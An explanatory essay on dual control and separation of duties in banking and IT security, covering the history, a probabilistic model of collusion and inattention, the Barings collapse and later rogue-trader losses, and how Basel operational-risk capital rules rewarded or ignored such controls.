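# Dual control and separation of duties in banking and IT security, and what their adoption suggests for AI that answers to institutions

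## What dual control and separation of duties are

Dual control and separation of duties are rules that keep one person from taking money or changing an important record alone. Dual control, also called the two-person rule or the four-eyes principle, requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a single action. Separation of duties, which accountants often call segregation of duties, splits a task among people so that no one person can both commit a wrong and conceal it. Banks apply both to payments, loans and vaults. Companies apply them to purchasing and bookkeeping, and security teams apply them to changes in computer systems.

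Suppose a company writes to its bank and asks it to send £80,000 to a supplier. A clerk in the payments department enters the supplier's account number, the amount and a reference, and the software holds the payment as pending. An officer compares the entry with the customer's letter and either sends it back or approves it, which releases the money. A bookkeeper in another team then records the payment in the ledger, debiting the customer's account and crediting the account that the bank itself keeps at another bank for settling payments. The next morning, a fourth employee reconciles the ledger with the other bank's statement, checking line by line that they match.

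Now suppose that the clerk is a thief and types in his brother's account number. The officer has the letter to compare it with. If the officer is the thief, he can approve payments but has no way to enter one. And a payment that somehow goes out without a proper ledger entry turns up the next morning as a line on the statement with nothing to match it. Give all four jobs to one person, though, and he can pay his brother, book the payment as a fee, and report that everything agrees. (A good forgery of the customer's letter would still get through. All four employees would do their jobs honestly and the money would be gone.)

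Separation of duties prevents one person from both doing something and altering the record to hide it. Nick Leeson could do both at Barings, the London bank that his trading losses brought down in 1995. The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, gives examples of the rule in *Internal Routine and Controls*, part of its manual for examiners. A loan officer should not do more than one of these jobs: make the loan, pay out the money, or take in the repayments. Someone who can sign the bank's official cheques should not reconcile the cheque ledger.

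The first two steps of the payment are called a maker-checker workflow, in which one person enters a transaction and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. Software can enforce this requirement. The FDIC manual describes automatic holds on dormant accounts, where a teller can open the account for a customer but needs a second person to authorise the transaction.

Dual control in its strict sense differs from separation of duties, though bankers do confuse the two. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006), a short reply to a reader's question, gives the example of a vault that opens with a key and a combination. One employee has the key and another knows the combination, so neither can reach the cash alone. In the payment example, by contrast, the clerk and the officer do different work at different times.

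A bank can have either control without the other. Two officers who open the vault together and also keep its books are under dual control, but their duties aren't separated, so together they can take cash and hide the theft. A cashier works alone at a cash drawer, without dual control, but someone counts the drawer before the staff go home. Ross Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), explains the choice by how quickly the bank would notice a theft. The bank would find missing cash the same evening, so a count is enough. A bank guarantee is a promise to cover another bank's loan if the borrower defaults. A crook who obtains one corruptly can plunder the loan, and the bank won't notice until the default, so it wants two signatures at the start.

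NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, divides separation of duties into static and dynamic forms. A static rule bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles. A dynamic rule applies when the roles are used, and lets any authorised person take the first step and any *other* authorised person take the second. A small team can therefore swap jobs under a dynamic rule, since a clerk can prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, but never do both for the same voucher.

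These controls depend on software that some people can change. Privileged access means the right to change systems, permissions or logs, as an administrator can. Anderson points out that a bank's several ledgers may all be views of one database, which a technician with an editing tool could alter directly. An administrator could also create two fictitious users and use them to authorise a large payment. The log would show a maker and a checker, although one person had acted as both. For such reasons, NIST's control on separation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, separates the staff who administer access from the audit functions.

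### Origins

Requiring a second person to be present is a practice older than banking. In the ancient Middle East, a farmer who put oil or sheep into the communal store received clay tokens inside a clay envelope that bore the warehouse keeper's seal. To return the goods, the keeper broke the seal in front of a witness. Anderson suggests that this may be the oldest known security protocol. Modern vaults use much the same idea, which bankers call joint custody. The FDIC wants two people to share control of reserve cash, negotiable collateral, blank official cheques and unissued bank cards, and notes that if each of them guards their key or combination, only collusion can defeat the arrangement.

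Double-entry bookkeeping developed because some medieval trading firms became too big for the owner's family to supervise and had to hire managers from outside. Clerks recorded every transaction twice, as a debit in one book and a credit in another, and in all but the smallest firms different clerks kept the two books. The books had to balance at the end of the day, so most frauds needed at least two people. Historians have found double-entry records from Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo, and the first book on the method came out in 1494.

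Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes the idea among its eight principles for designing secure systems, under the name "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. The paper credits this observation to Roger Needham in 1973 and gives bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. According to the paper, ordinary access controls at the time could not require two users to agree before a file was changed. A user would have had to program that rule, and only a few advanced systems allowed that.

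David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney published the commercial version in April 1987. They complained that security research had followed the needs of the defence establishment, which worries most about who can read a record, whereas a bank worries more about who can change one. They proposed a policy built on separation of duties, "well-formed" transactions and an audit trail. Their proposal prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings are in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

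In plain words, and leaving out the notation, Clark and Wilson's main rules are these:

1. Protected records, such as account balances, change only through approved procedures and never by direct editing.
2. Every approved procedure leaves the records valid. If the books balanced before a payment, they balance after it, and a separate check can confirm that they do.
3. Outside data, such as a form that a clerk fills in, becomes a protected record only through a procedure made for the purpose.
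4. The system establishes who each user is, and lets that user run only certain procedures on certain records.
5. Those permissions divide the work so that duties stay separate.
6. Every procedure writes enough to a log for someone to reconstruct what happened, and the log accepts additions but no deletions.
7. Only security officers can change the lists of permissions.

The fifth rule requires an appropriate separation of duties but doesn't define what would be appropriate, and Anderson found hardly any systematic discussion in the accounting literature of how to design one. The second rule is also weaker than it looks, because the books still balance after a payment into the wrong account. The rules also don't fit everything that works in practice. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, examined a product that many firms were using to protect financial transactions. It enforced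 a sensible policy that included separation of duties, but it didn't satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules.

### What a second person is worth

The argument for requiring a second person rests on probability. *CC Separation of Duties*, a Missouri Office of Administration guideline for state agencies, states that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That seems right, but it leaves open how much less likely collusion is.

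A tempting answer is to multiply. If 1% of staff would steal, and a theft now takes two thieves, then the rate should be 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This is wrong, because the second person need not be a thief who happens to be sitting at the next desk. The thief can recruit someone, or can rely on a colleague who approves things without reading them. Call the share of staff who would steal p, the chance that the second person joins in c, and the chance that an honest second person approves without looking r. Then:

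theft rate = p × [c + (1 − c) × r]

With the invented values p = 1%, c = 5% and r = 40%, the bracket is 5% + 95% × 40% = 43%, and the theft rate is 0.43%. That is 43 times the 0.01% that multiplying gives. With nobody checking, the rate would be 1%, so the second person cuts theft by a bit more than half.

Inattention accounts for most of what remains, since 38 of the 43 points in the bracket come from honest colleagues who did not look. Eliminating collusion while leaving r unchanged would lower the rate only to 0.40%, whereas reducing r to 10% would lower it to about 0.15%. Other inputs would shift the balance, but a bank that worries only about collusion and never checks whether its approvers read what they approve could easily be working on the smaller problem.

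The formula omits some factors that lower the risk and others that raise it. Some would-be thieves won't try if they know a colleague will check, so p should fall once the control exists. But a thief chooses which colleague to approach, so c is higher than it would be for a colleague chosen at random. For this reason, NIST's text on dual authorisation, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, suggests rotating approvers. An outsider may not need an accomplice. As Anderson notes, taking over two clerks' PCs is easier than corrupting two clerks, particularly when all the firm's machines are configured the same way.

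Anderson reports that when most bankers still worked in branches, banks in the English-speaking world sacked about 1% of their staff each year, typically for embezzling a few thousand dollars. That figure covers only people whom the banks caught and dismissed in a year, so it doesn't estimate how many would steal given the chance, but it does make 1% a plausible starting value for p.

### Costs, and what small firms do instead

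The £80,000 payment took four people, though one could have made it. It also had to wait for the officer, and if the only officer with approval rights is off sick, it waits until somebody finds another. That delay is a nuisance when the payment is for a supplier's invoice, but it can be much worse when a system is failing. G5 Cybersecurity advises organisations to weigh that risk wherever someone has to respond at once. Anderson gives the example of a cash-machine network that goes down at a weekend. The engineer on call gets into the live system from home and fixes it, and the auditors go through the log afterwards.

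A less visible drawback is that these controls use up staff's patience. Staff will tolerate only so much security procedure, a limit Anderson calls their compliance budget, and a typical company already has a checklist of about 300 internal controls to maintain. When procedures get in the way of the work, helpful subordinates and authoritarian managers bypass them. An approver who has an hour to clear two hundred payments can bring r in the formula to 40%.

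Even a large bank cannot split every duty. Anderson estimates that such a bank has thirty or forty people it has to trust, including the chief executive, the chief dealer and the top system administrators. He advises banks to know who these people are, keep their number down, pay them well and watch them discreetly.

Small firms have fewer people to divide duties among. The Minneapolis Fed's *Internal Controls* (2012), a note to the banks that this regional arm of the US central bank supervises, says that different people should have custody of assets, authorise transactions and record them. It adds that this is hard at a small community bank, where officers and staff each have several jobs. Such a bank can fall back on what supervisors call compensating controls: another employee spot-checks entries and reports, auditors concentrate on the places where separation is missing, and managers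 may occasionally rotate duties.

Time off is also a control. The FDIC recommends that every bank officer and employee be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. An embezzler usually has to be present to falsify records and answer questions, so a long absence tends to expose the scheme, but only if someone else does the absent person's work.

These substitutes are cheap because they work after the event. A small bank that spot-checks on Fridays won't find a Tuesday theft until Friday. If it can recover the money, accepting that delay to save money may be sensible. If the payment has gone abroad and can't be recalled, the check does little more than reveal the loss.

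### Four questions about adoption

Knowing how a control works does not explain why anyone adopts it. The bank pays the fourth employee every month against a loss that may never come, and an officer who used to send payments on his own authority now has to ask. Four questions help to explain why an organisation accepted all this, or had it forced on it:

- What loss came first?
- Who could compel adoption?
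- Who paid?
- Whose power was limited?

The last question is easy to overlook because most of the controls described so far bind clerks, tellers and traders, and their superiors impose them. McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company with reported assets of $100 million, collapsed in 1938 after it emerged that a fifth of its recorded assets and inventory did not exist. Its president, Philip Musica, had carried out the fraud with his three brothers. The auditors had not checked the inventories and, according to Anderson, had not considered separation of duties within the company. Even if they had, splitting work among clerks would probably not have stopped a president who could give all of them orders. Auditors call it management override when someone uses rank to set aside controls that bind everyone else. The comparison with AI is difficult here because the proposal is for AI systems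 that would refuse an unauthorised order even from the person in charge.

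## The collapse of Barings and the separation of trading from settlement

A trading firm has a front office, where staff buy and sell, and a back office, where staff confirm each trade with the other side, settle it and record it. At Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of the London bank, Nick Leeson ran both. His losses had reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, or £927 million with the cost of closing out his positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million.

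The bank's own auditors had spotted the weakness and recommended in 1994 that Leeson stop running the back office, but he continued. Barings therefore knew about a control that would have helped, and the question is why the bank didn't use it.

### How Leeson hid the losses

Dattatreya and Kalmijn (2006), two consultants, recount that Leeson joined Barings' settlement department in London in 1989 and moved to Singapore in April 1992 to set up settlement there. That July he began working on the floor of SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange, and he took on trading without giving up his settlement job.

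Barings called Leeson's authorised trading "switching". Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, and the two prices sometimes differed. Leeson had permission to buy the cheaper contract, sell the same amount of the more expensive one, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Because the two sides offset each other, a fall in the Nikkei should have cost the bank very little. Instead, he bet on the market's direction and lost money almost from the start.

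Leeson put the losses in account 88888, which he opened in July 1992 as an error account. Firms normally use such accounts to hold trades they can't immediately reconcile while somebody investigates. But Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove this one from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London, according to *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that quotes heavily from the official inquiry. Dattatreya and Kalmijn trace the account's first use to a junior employee who had confirmed a purchase as a sale. The mistake cost about $35,000, five times the employee's annual salary.

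Hiding a loss took work in both offices. Leeson would arrange a trade on the exchange floor between account 88888 and one of the switching accounts, at the market price. He would then tell the settlement staff to enter a different price in the books. On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from a switching account. The price on the floor was 18,950 and the average price in the books was 19,019. Each point on a contract was worth ¥500, so the change moved this much between the accounts:

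6,984 × (19,019 − 18,950) × ¥500 ≈ ¥241 million

The switching account showed that sum as a profit, and account 88888 absorbed it as a loss. Five such trades between 20 and 26 January moved a net ¥2.2 billion. A trader with no authority over the back office could have made the floor trade but could not have changed the price in the books. Barings believed that Leeson's switching had earned £28.5 million in 1994, but he had lost £185 million.

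Leeson could fake records more easily than cash. An exchange requires traders to deposit money, called margin, and to add more each day that their positions lose value. SIMEX required margin whatever the books in Singapore showed, so Leeson asked London for it. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons in July 1995 that London had sent the money without independently checking the requests (Hansard, 1995). Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans.

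Some staff noticed that the requests looked wrong. From November 1994, the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum, split equally between the bank's own positions and those of its clients. Real margin calls would almost never divide like that day after day. The group treasurer distrusted the figures but attributed them to sloppy bookkeeping. In February 1995, a settlements clerk from London found that a clerk in Singapore took the day's total and made up the breakdown.

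Leeson also sold options, which brought in money at once but exposed him to large payouts if the Nikkei moved far in either direction. An earthquake hit Kobe on 17 January, and the Nikkei fell from 19,350 that day to 17,950 by the 23rd. Leeson bought futures on a huge scale, possibly to hold the market up. His cumulative loss rose from £208 million at the end of December to £827 million eight weeks later, and the Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a quarter of the eventual total came on a single day. He fled Singapore on 23 February, and administrators took over the bank three days later.

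### Why nobody acted on the audit

Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in the summer of 1994. They called Leeson's control of both offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They wanted him to give up four duties:

- supervising the back-office team
- signing cheques
- approving the reconciliations with SIMEX
- approving the bank reconciliations

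Simon Jones, a director of the Singapore company, told the auditors that Leeson would stop doing these four things "with immediate effect", but Leeson continued to do them all.

Jones explained himself years later in court, during a lawsuit against the auditors. The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director* reports his testimony that Peter Norris, the bank's chief executive, had told him to concentrate on problems in New York. The final audit report reached his offices on 1 November 1994, but in an envelope marked confidential and addressed to another manager, who was away. Jones said he regretted the delay and had "prioritised wrongly". The judge asked why he hadn't just sent Leeson the report and told him to get on with it.

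According to an earlier account in The Independent, Leeson saw the recommendations and told Ron Baker, his boss in London, that he could handle the situation. The newspaper also blamed rivalry inside the bank over who managed the business. Leeson formally had several bosses, but Jones and James Bax, the regional manager, told the inquiry they had not felt operationally responsible for him. His superiors in London and Tokyo disagreed about who supervised his daily trading.

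Cost was also a factor, though no source gives a price for a separate manager. According to *Not Just One Man*, senior managers told the auditors that Singapore didn't have enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, even one who also took on some compliance duties. Dattatreya and Kalmijn write that Barings thought a separate back-office manager too expensive. Cost is at best a partial explanation, because Jones could have signed the cheques and approved the reconciliations himself without Barings hiring anybody.

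Leeson's standing probably mattered more. His bosses in London believed that he had produced about half of the firm's profits in 1994, and they proposed a bonus of $720,000 for him. Taking away his back office would have meant telling him that the bank did not trust him to report his own results. The auditors could recommend the change but could not enforce it.

In another warning, SIMEX wrote to the Singapore company on 11 January about a margin shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888, and asked why the staff had been unable to explain the problem while Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

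The bank might well have survived if Jones had carried out the audit's advice in November and a new head of the back office had looked into account 88888 before Christmas. The loss at that point was roughly £200 million, which was terrible but smaller than the bank's capital. About three-quarters of the final £827 million loss came in 1995.

### What the inquiry concluded and what supervisors required

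Clarke announced an inquiry the day after the collapse and gave it to the Board of Banking Supervision, a panel that advised the Bank of England. The Board's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) appeared on 18 July. The Board found that controls and risk management had failed almost totally, amid managerial confusion. It blamed a number of people at Barings who had not done their jobs properly, rather than the complexity of derivatives.

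The Board called clear separation of duties fundamental to any effective control system. It also told managers to understand the businesses they ran, establish who was responsible for each activity, set up independent risk management, and quickly fix whatever problems the auditors found. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister reached similar conclusions about the controls but were harsher on two executives, Norris and Bax. According to the Bank of England's *Annual Report under the Banking Act for 1995/96* (1996), the inspectors found that both men had tried to play down a debt that Leeson had invented to cover a hole in the accounts. The Board, which lacked access to local managers and papers in Singapore, found no evidence of a cover-up.

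None of this created a new legal duty for banks to separate trading from settlement. The Board made 17 recommendations to the Bank of England, all about its supervision of banks, and saw no case for wholesale changes to the Banking Act. Some politicians thought this feeble. In the Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), Viscount Falkland compared the first three recommendations to a car manual that tells the owner to put the key in the ignition.

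The Bank of England changed how it supervised banks. Its supervisors had already begun to meet banks' internal auditors, and they now extended these meetings, mainly at the major British banks. They could send outside accountants to report on a bank's overseas operations as well as the bank itself, and they had each bank name a director who would answer for the accuracy of its returns. The Bank also asked to meet the chairmen of audit committees. Some banks objected and wanted their executives present, and the Bank agreed, subject to a review after a year. These measures addressed part of the Barings problem, because the auditors' warning had reached only the managers who ignored it. A supervisor who talked to those auditors in the autumn of 1994 might have learned that Leeson ran both trading and settlement.

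International guidance took three more years. In January, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for banks, circulated a *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), with an appendix on what supervisors had learned from past failures. The final version, *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), followed in September. Its thirteen principles cover the board's oversight, risk assessment, separation of duties, the flow of information, monitoring and the supervisors' own evaluations. Under one of them, banks should not give staff conflicting responsibilities.

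The framework is guidance for supervisors, and the committee cannot fine a bank that ignores it. The committee's earlier papers had already discussed controls in trading and derivatives. The 1998 text applied the principles to everything a bank does and gave supervisors a common list to check banks against. The committee acknowledged that some banks had not yet put the whole framework into practice.

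In December 1996 the Federal Reserve also advised American banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, including traders, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, and to cut off their remote access during that time. The FDIC recommends the same length of absence. Supervisors only recommend this policy, known as mandatory leave, but a bank that adopts it makes the leave mandatory for its employees. Ethical Systems' *Case Study* presents mandatory leave as part of the response to Barings. That is plausible, because the Singapore office coped badly with SIMEX's questions while Leeson was away, but a loss in New York later in 1995 gave American supervisors at least as good a reason.

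### Daiwa, Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS

The New York loss was at a branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader there, confessed in July 1995 that he had lost about $1.1 billion over eleven years. When he became a trader in 1984, he kept his job running the branch's custody department, which looked after securities for the bank and its customers. To cover his losses he sold securities out of custody and forged the statements that would have shown them missing. For most of that time the branch did not separate his duties even on paper. Federal Reserve examiners criticised the arrangement in 1993, and managers promised to change it, but nobody checked the holdings directly with the outside bank that kept them, which would have exposed him.

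Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks, had a separate back office, but its currency trader John Rusnak still lost $691 million before the bank found out in February 2002. He entered pairs of fake options whose prices cancelled out, so no cash had to move. He then persuaded back-office staff that they needn't confirm these pairs with the other side, usually a bank in Asia that they would have had to phone at night. Eugene Ludwig, a former US bank regulator who investigated for the parent company, also found that the staff who checked Rusnak's valuations took their exchange rates from Rusnak's own computer. The bank had not wanted to pay about $10,000 for an independent feed. Rusnak could also trade from home and on holiday, so his time off was a poor check on his trading.

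Société Générale, the French bank, lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 when it closed the positions of Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader in Paris. The bank had separate offices for trading and settlement, and a large control staff. Kerviel booked fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones, and cancelled or replaced them before anyone could confirm them. The checks produced more than 70 alerts, by the bank's later count. Most of the control staff followed their procedures and asked Kerviel for an explanation, but they generally didn't check whether it was true, and their instructions didn't require them to. Eurex, a derivatives exchange, wrote to the bank about his trading in November 2007, and he explained that away as well. He told investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007, and that this should have alerted his managers.

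At UBS, the Swiss bank, Kweku Adoboli lost $2.3 billion on a London desk that traded exchange-traded funds. The bank discovered the loss in September 2011, more than three years after the Kerviel affair had given every large bank a reason to look for fictitious offsetting trades. Adoboli also invented such trades, and he postponed their settlement dates to delay requests for confirmation. UBS had a separate operations division, but the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, found that the division's staff understood their main job to be helping the traders. It also found that nobody had properly challenged the desk's unexplained profits or its breaches of risk limits.

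These later banks had mostly adopted the structure that Barings lacked. Their weak point was r, which in the previous section's formula is the chance that an honest second person approves without looking. A clerk who doubts a trader's story has to ring a counterparty at night or go to the boss of someone who earns many times as much and whose profits pay for the department. If the clerk's job description only requires asking the trader for an explanation, accepting the answer is easy and arguably correct.

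Separation of duties also doesn't remove what a trader learned in an earlier back-office job. Leeson, Iguchi, Kerviel and Adoboli had all worked in support departments before they traded, and they knew which reports people read, which confirmations arrived late and which excuses worked.

Three famous failures are weak evidence against separate offices, because a back office that catches a false trade on its second day doesn't make the news. Studies of bank losses are a better guide to how often back offices catch false trades early.

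### Whether losses or rules drove adoption

Barings knew that it should separate trading from settlement, but this knowledge was not enough to make it give up a convenient arrangement with a profitable trader. Its auditors had stated the rule clearly in 1994, seven years after Clark and Wilson built a security policy around separation of duties. The Reserve Bank of Australia said many would regard the practices that Barings neglected as quite basic.

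The collapse of Barings in February 1995 made the case for separation easy to win. An auditor who wanted to take the back office away from a trader could now point to a bank more than 230 years old that had failed because nobody had done so. Official rules came later and mostly formalized that lesson. Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS all had separate back offices, which suggests that the structure had become normal by the 2000s, although three banks are a small sample. It is hard to tell how much of this change supervisors caused and how much banks made out of fear of a similar loss. Fear seems the better explanation for the first few years, because the Basel framework didn't exist until late 1998 and was only guidance even then. The capital charge for operational risk, which gave banks a financial reason to care about such failures, came later still.

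National supervisors were responsible for enforcement and could examine a bank, order it to correct its controls, and, as a last resort, close it. Their demands limited the power of traders and of the managers who protected them. The banks, and so their shareholders, paid for the extra staff.

Shareholders had also borne much of the cost of the Barings collapse, along with the bank's bondholders. The Dutch group ING took over the business, and Clarke refused to use public money. Leeson got six and a half years in a Singapore prison. The managers responsible left the bank, and English courts barred several of them from serving as company directors, but The Independent reported that Bax and Jones would not face criminal charges in Singapore. A disciplinary tribunal severely reprimanded Jones and ordered him to pay £5,000 in costs, according to Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD*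 (2002).

The outside auditors paid only a small part of what was claimed from them. Coopers & Lybrand had judged the Singapore controls satisfactory in 1994, and its successor firm reportedly paid about £75 million to settle a £1 billion claim. Deloitte & Touche, which had audited the Singapore company in earlier years, contested the claim against it. The High Court found Deloitte negligent in 2003 but awarded just over £1.5 million on a claim of more than £1 billion, according to *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a note by 7KBW, the barristers' chambers that helped to defend the firm. *Court rules Deloitte was negligent in Barings collapse* (Mesure, 2003) reported that the judge held the bank itself largely to blame.

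Regulators did fine some of the other banks. The French banking commission fined Société Générale €4 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of what Kerviel lost. UBS paid the British regulator £29.7 million, about 2% of its loss. Fines so small compared with the losses can't have added much to a bank's reasons for strengthening its back office. Daiwa paid far more, a criminal fine of $340 million, and American regulators expelled it from the country. But its managers had known about Iguchi's losses for about two months and helped to hide them from the Federal Reserve, and the criminal case centred on that concealment.

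## The Basel II capital charge for operational risk

Basel II, the capital rules that the Basel Committee agreed in 2004, was meant to make banks hold capital against operational risk every year, including years when nothing went wrong. A fine, by contrast, comes only after a failure. The Committee defined operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events. That definition covers a trader who settles his own trades, but also lawsuits, floods and typing errors.

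Supervisors were slow to adopt a capital charge for operational risk. According to *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* (Sands, Liao and Ma, 2016), in 1998 they still saw their job as encouraging banks to improve their controls. But Barings had shown that encouragement was not always enough. If weak controls also raised a bank's capital requirement, they would cost the bank money every year, and its managers could weigh that cost against the salary of a separate back-office manager. Some economists suspected that supervisors had another reason for the charge, which was to make up for an expected drop in the capital that banks held against bad loans under Basel II.

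### What the charge costs

Capital here mostly means shareholders' money. A bank that needs €150 million more capital has to fund €150 million of its loans and other assets with shareholders' money instead of deposits or bonds. It doesn't pay this money as a fee or keep it in a vault. Shareholders take losses first, so they expect a higher return than lenders do. If shareholders want 10% and lenders would accept 4% (both figures are invented), the requirement costs the bank the 6% difference on €150 million, or €9 million a year.

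Sands and colleagues estimated that the world's 30 most systemically important banks had about $411 billion of equity tied up by operational risk. At the same hypothetical 6%, that equity would cost them roughly $25 billion a year.

### Three ways to calculate it

The simplest method appears in the Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach*:

capital = 15% × average gross income over the past three years

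Gross income is net interest income plus other net income, before operating expenses, and the average excludes years when it was zero or negative. A bank with gross income of €1 billion a year must therefore hold €150 million. The charge is the same whether four people handle each payment or one clerk enters, approves and records them all, so hiring a separate back office adds to the wage bill without reducing the charge.

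Income is also an odd measure of risk. The Committee noticed that a bank's income could drop after a large operational loss, which would lower its capital requirement.

The Basel II version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* sets out the second method, in which a bank divides its gross income among eight business lines and multiplies each line's income by the percentage set for that line.

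| Percentage of gross income | Business lines |
|---|---|
| 18% | Corporate finance; trading and sales; payment and settlement |
| 15% | Commercial banking; agency services |
| 12% | Retail banking; asset management; retail brokerage |

The bank adds up the eight results for each year and averages the totals over three years, counting a negative total as zero. If the bank in the example earns €600 million from retail banking and €400 million from trading, it must hold €72 million in capital for each, a total of €144 million. It could lower the charge by moving from trading into retail, but not by taking back-office work away from its traders.

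The third method was the advanced measurement approach, under which a bank used its own model, with its supervisor's permission. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* did not prescribe a design. It required enough capital to cover losses over one year with 99.9% confidence, so that losses would exceed the capital in only one year out of a thousand. In a common design, the bank estimated how often each type of loss occurred and how large it could be, simulated many thousands of years, and read off the loss at the 99.9% point. The model had to draw on four kinds of information:

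- the bank's own losses, over at least five years (three when it first adopted the method)
- losses at other banks
- experts' scenarios of rare disasters
- factors reflecting the business environment and the bank's internal controls

Only this method let a bank reduce its charge by improving its controls. Suppose a trader settles his own trades, and the bank's experts estimate a 1 in 200 chance each year of a €500 million unauthorised trading loss. Because that chance is greater than 1 in 1,000, the charge must be at least €500 million. The bank then has someone else settle the trades, and the experts lower their estimate to 1 in 2,000. If the bank faces no other large risk, the €500 million loss now lies beyond the 99.9% point, and the charge falls to the amount needed to cover its smaller losses.

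That is a large reward for separation of duties, and it depends entirely on the experts' second estimate. Nobody can tell from five years of records whether the true chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000.

### How banks used the advanced approach

Small banks mostly used the basic method. The regulators of Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, writing guidance together as the Tri-party Group, expected the vast majority of their banks to choose one of the two simple methods. Among the very largest banks, the choice depended heavily on the country. Sands and colleagues report that most of the American banks used the advanced approach, but only one of the four British banks, Barclays, did.

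The results varied a lot. Operational risk made up 32% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which supervisors base capital requirements, at Bank of America and 16% at Barclays. Some variation is to be expected because banks do different business, and State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, which specialise in looking after other people's securities, had the highest shares. But Sands and colleagues thought that many of the differences came from the methods that banks and regulators chose.

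The spread in results is weak evidence that banks skewed their models to get low answers, because two honest teams could easily disagree tenfold about a loss that neither bank has ever suffered. Banks did have a motive, since a bank that built its own model also benefited from a small result, and Sands and colleagues list the potential for gaming among the reasons to avoid complex modelling.

The evidence on incentives is also mostly testimony. Sands and colleagues write that bankers saw operational risk capital as "more a tax than a controllable variable" and seldom mentioned it when they managed those risks. Sands had been chief executive of Standard Chartered, so he knew how bankers discussed these risks. But his bank didn't use the advanced approach, and under the simple methods the charge was much like a tax. Earlier work by Ames and colleagues, which the paper cites, is more telling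 because it covers banks that did use their own models. Most of those banks saw a significant gap between how they managed their risks and how they calculated the capital.

One likely reason is that the largest losses had little to do with separation of duties. Sands and colleagues sorted the 250 biggest publicly reported operational losses, which came to $468 billion:

| Type of loss | Share of the total |
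|---|---|
| Regulatory penalties and settlements | 76% |
| Fraud | 16% |
| Other legal settlements | 4% |
| Rogue traders | 3% |
| Cyber attacks | 1% |

Most of the regulatory losses came from selling bad products, such as mortgage securities and payment protection insurance. A second signature doesn't help much when the whole bank has decided to sell something it shouldn't. A model built to cover the worst year in a thousand would mainly reflect losses like these, so removing settlement from the head of trading's control might barely change the bank's capital charge.

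The Basel Committee proposed abolishing the advanced approach in March 2016. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and had eroded confidence in their capital ratios. Some banks wanted to keep parts of the approach. The Australian banking lobby, the ABA (2016), argued that keeping them would encourage further investment in risk management, though it also expected its members to need more capital under the new method. The Committee withdrew the advanced approach from its rules in December 2017.

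### The replacement and the loss multiplier

A single formula takes the place of all three methods in the current version of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator measures a bank's size from its accounts and resembles gross income. The business indicator component is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. For an indicator of €5 billion, the component is €120 million plus €600 million, or €720 million.

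The multiplier adjusts this figure for the bank's own history. AnalystPrep, a study site for finance exams, writes it as:

multiplier = ln[e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8]

BIC is the business indicator component. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. When the two are equal, the bracket equals e and the multiplier is 1. For the bank with a BIC of €720 million, this happens when losses average €48 million a year.

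| Average annual losses | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| €24 million | 0.83 | €597 million |
| €48 million | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €96 million | 1.24 | €894 million |

Better controls reduce a bank's capital requirement under this formula, but only gradually. If the bank halves its losses from €48 million to €24 million a year, its ten-year average falls by only €2.4 million after the first year, and its required capital by about €11 million. The full reduction of €123 million takes a decade. Controls that prevent a kind of disaster the bank has never had do not reduce its required capital.

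The surcharge after a disaster is also small compared with the loss itself. A single rogue-trading loss of €480 million would double this bank's average losses and add €174 million to its capital for ten years. At the invented rate of 6% a year, the extra capital would cost about €104 million over the decade. If the prospect of losing €480 million doesn't worry a bank, another €104 million is unlikely to change its behavior.

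National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank in their country. Banks must still disclose their losses, but the charge then depends only on the business indicator, much as it did under the basic method.

Regulators in several large markets have left banks' past losses out of the calculation. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects data on banks' losses, shows that the European Union has applied the new method without loss history since January 2025. Australia also leaves losses out, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count them.

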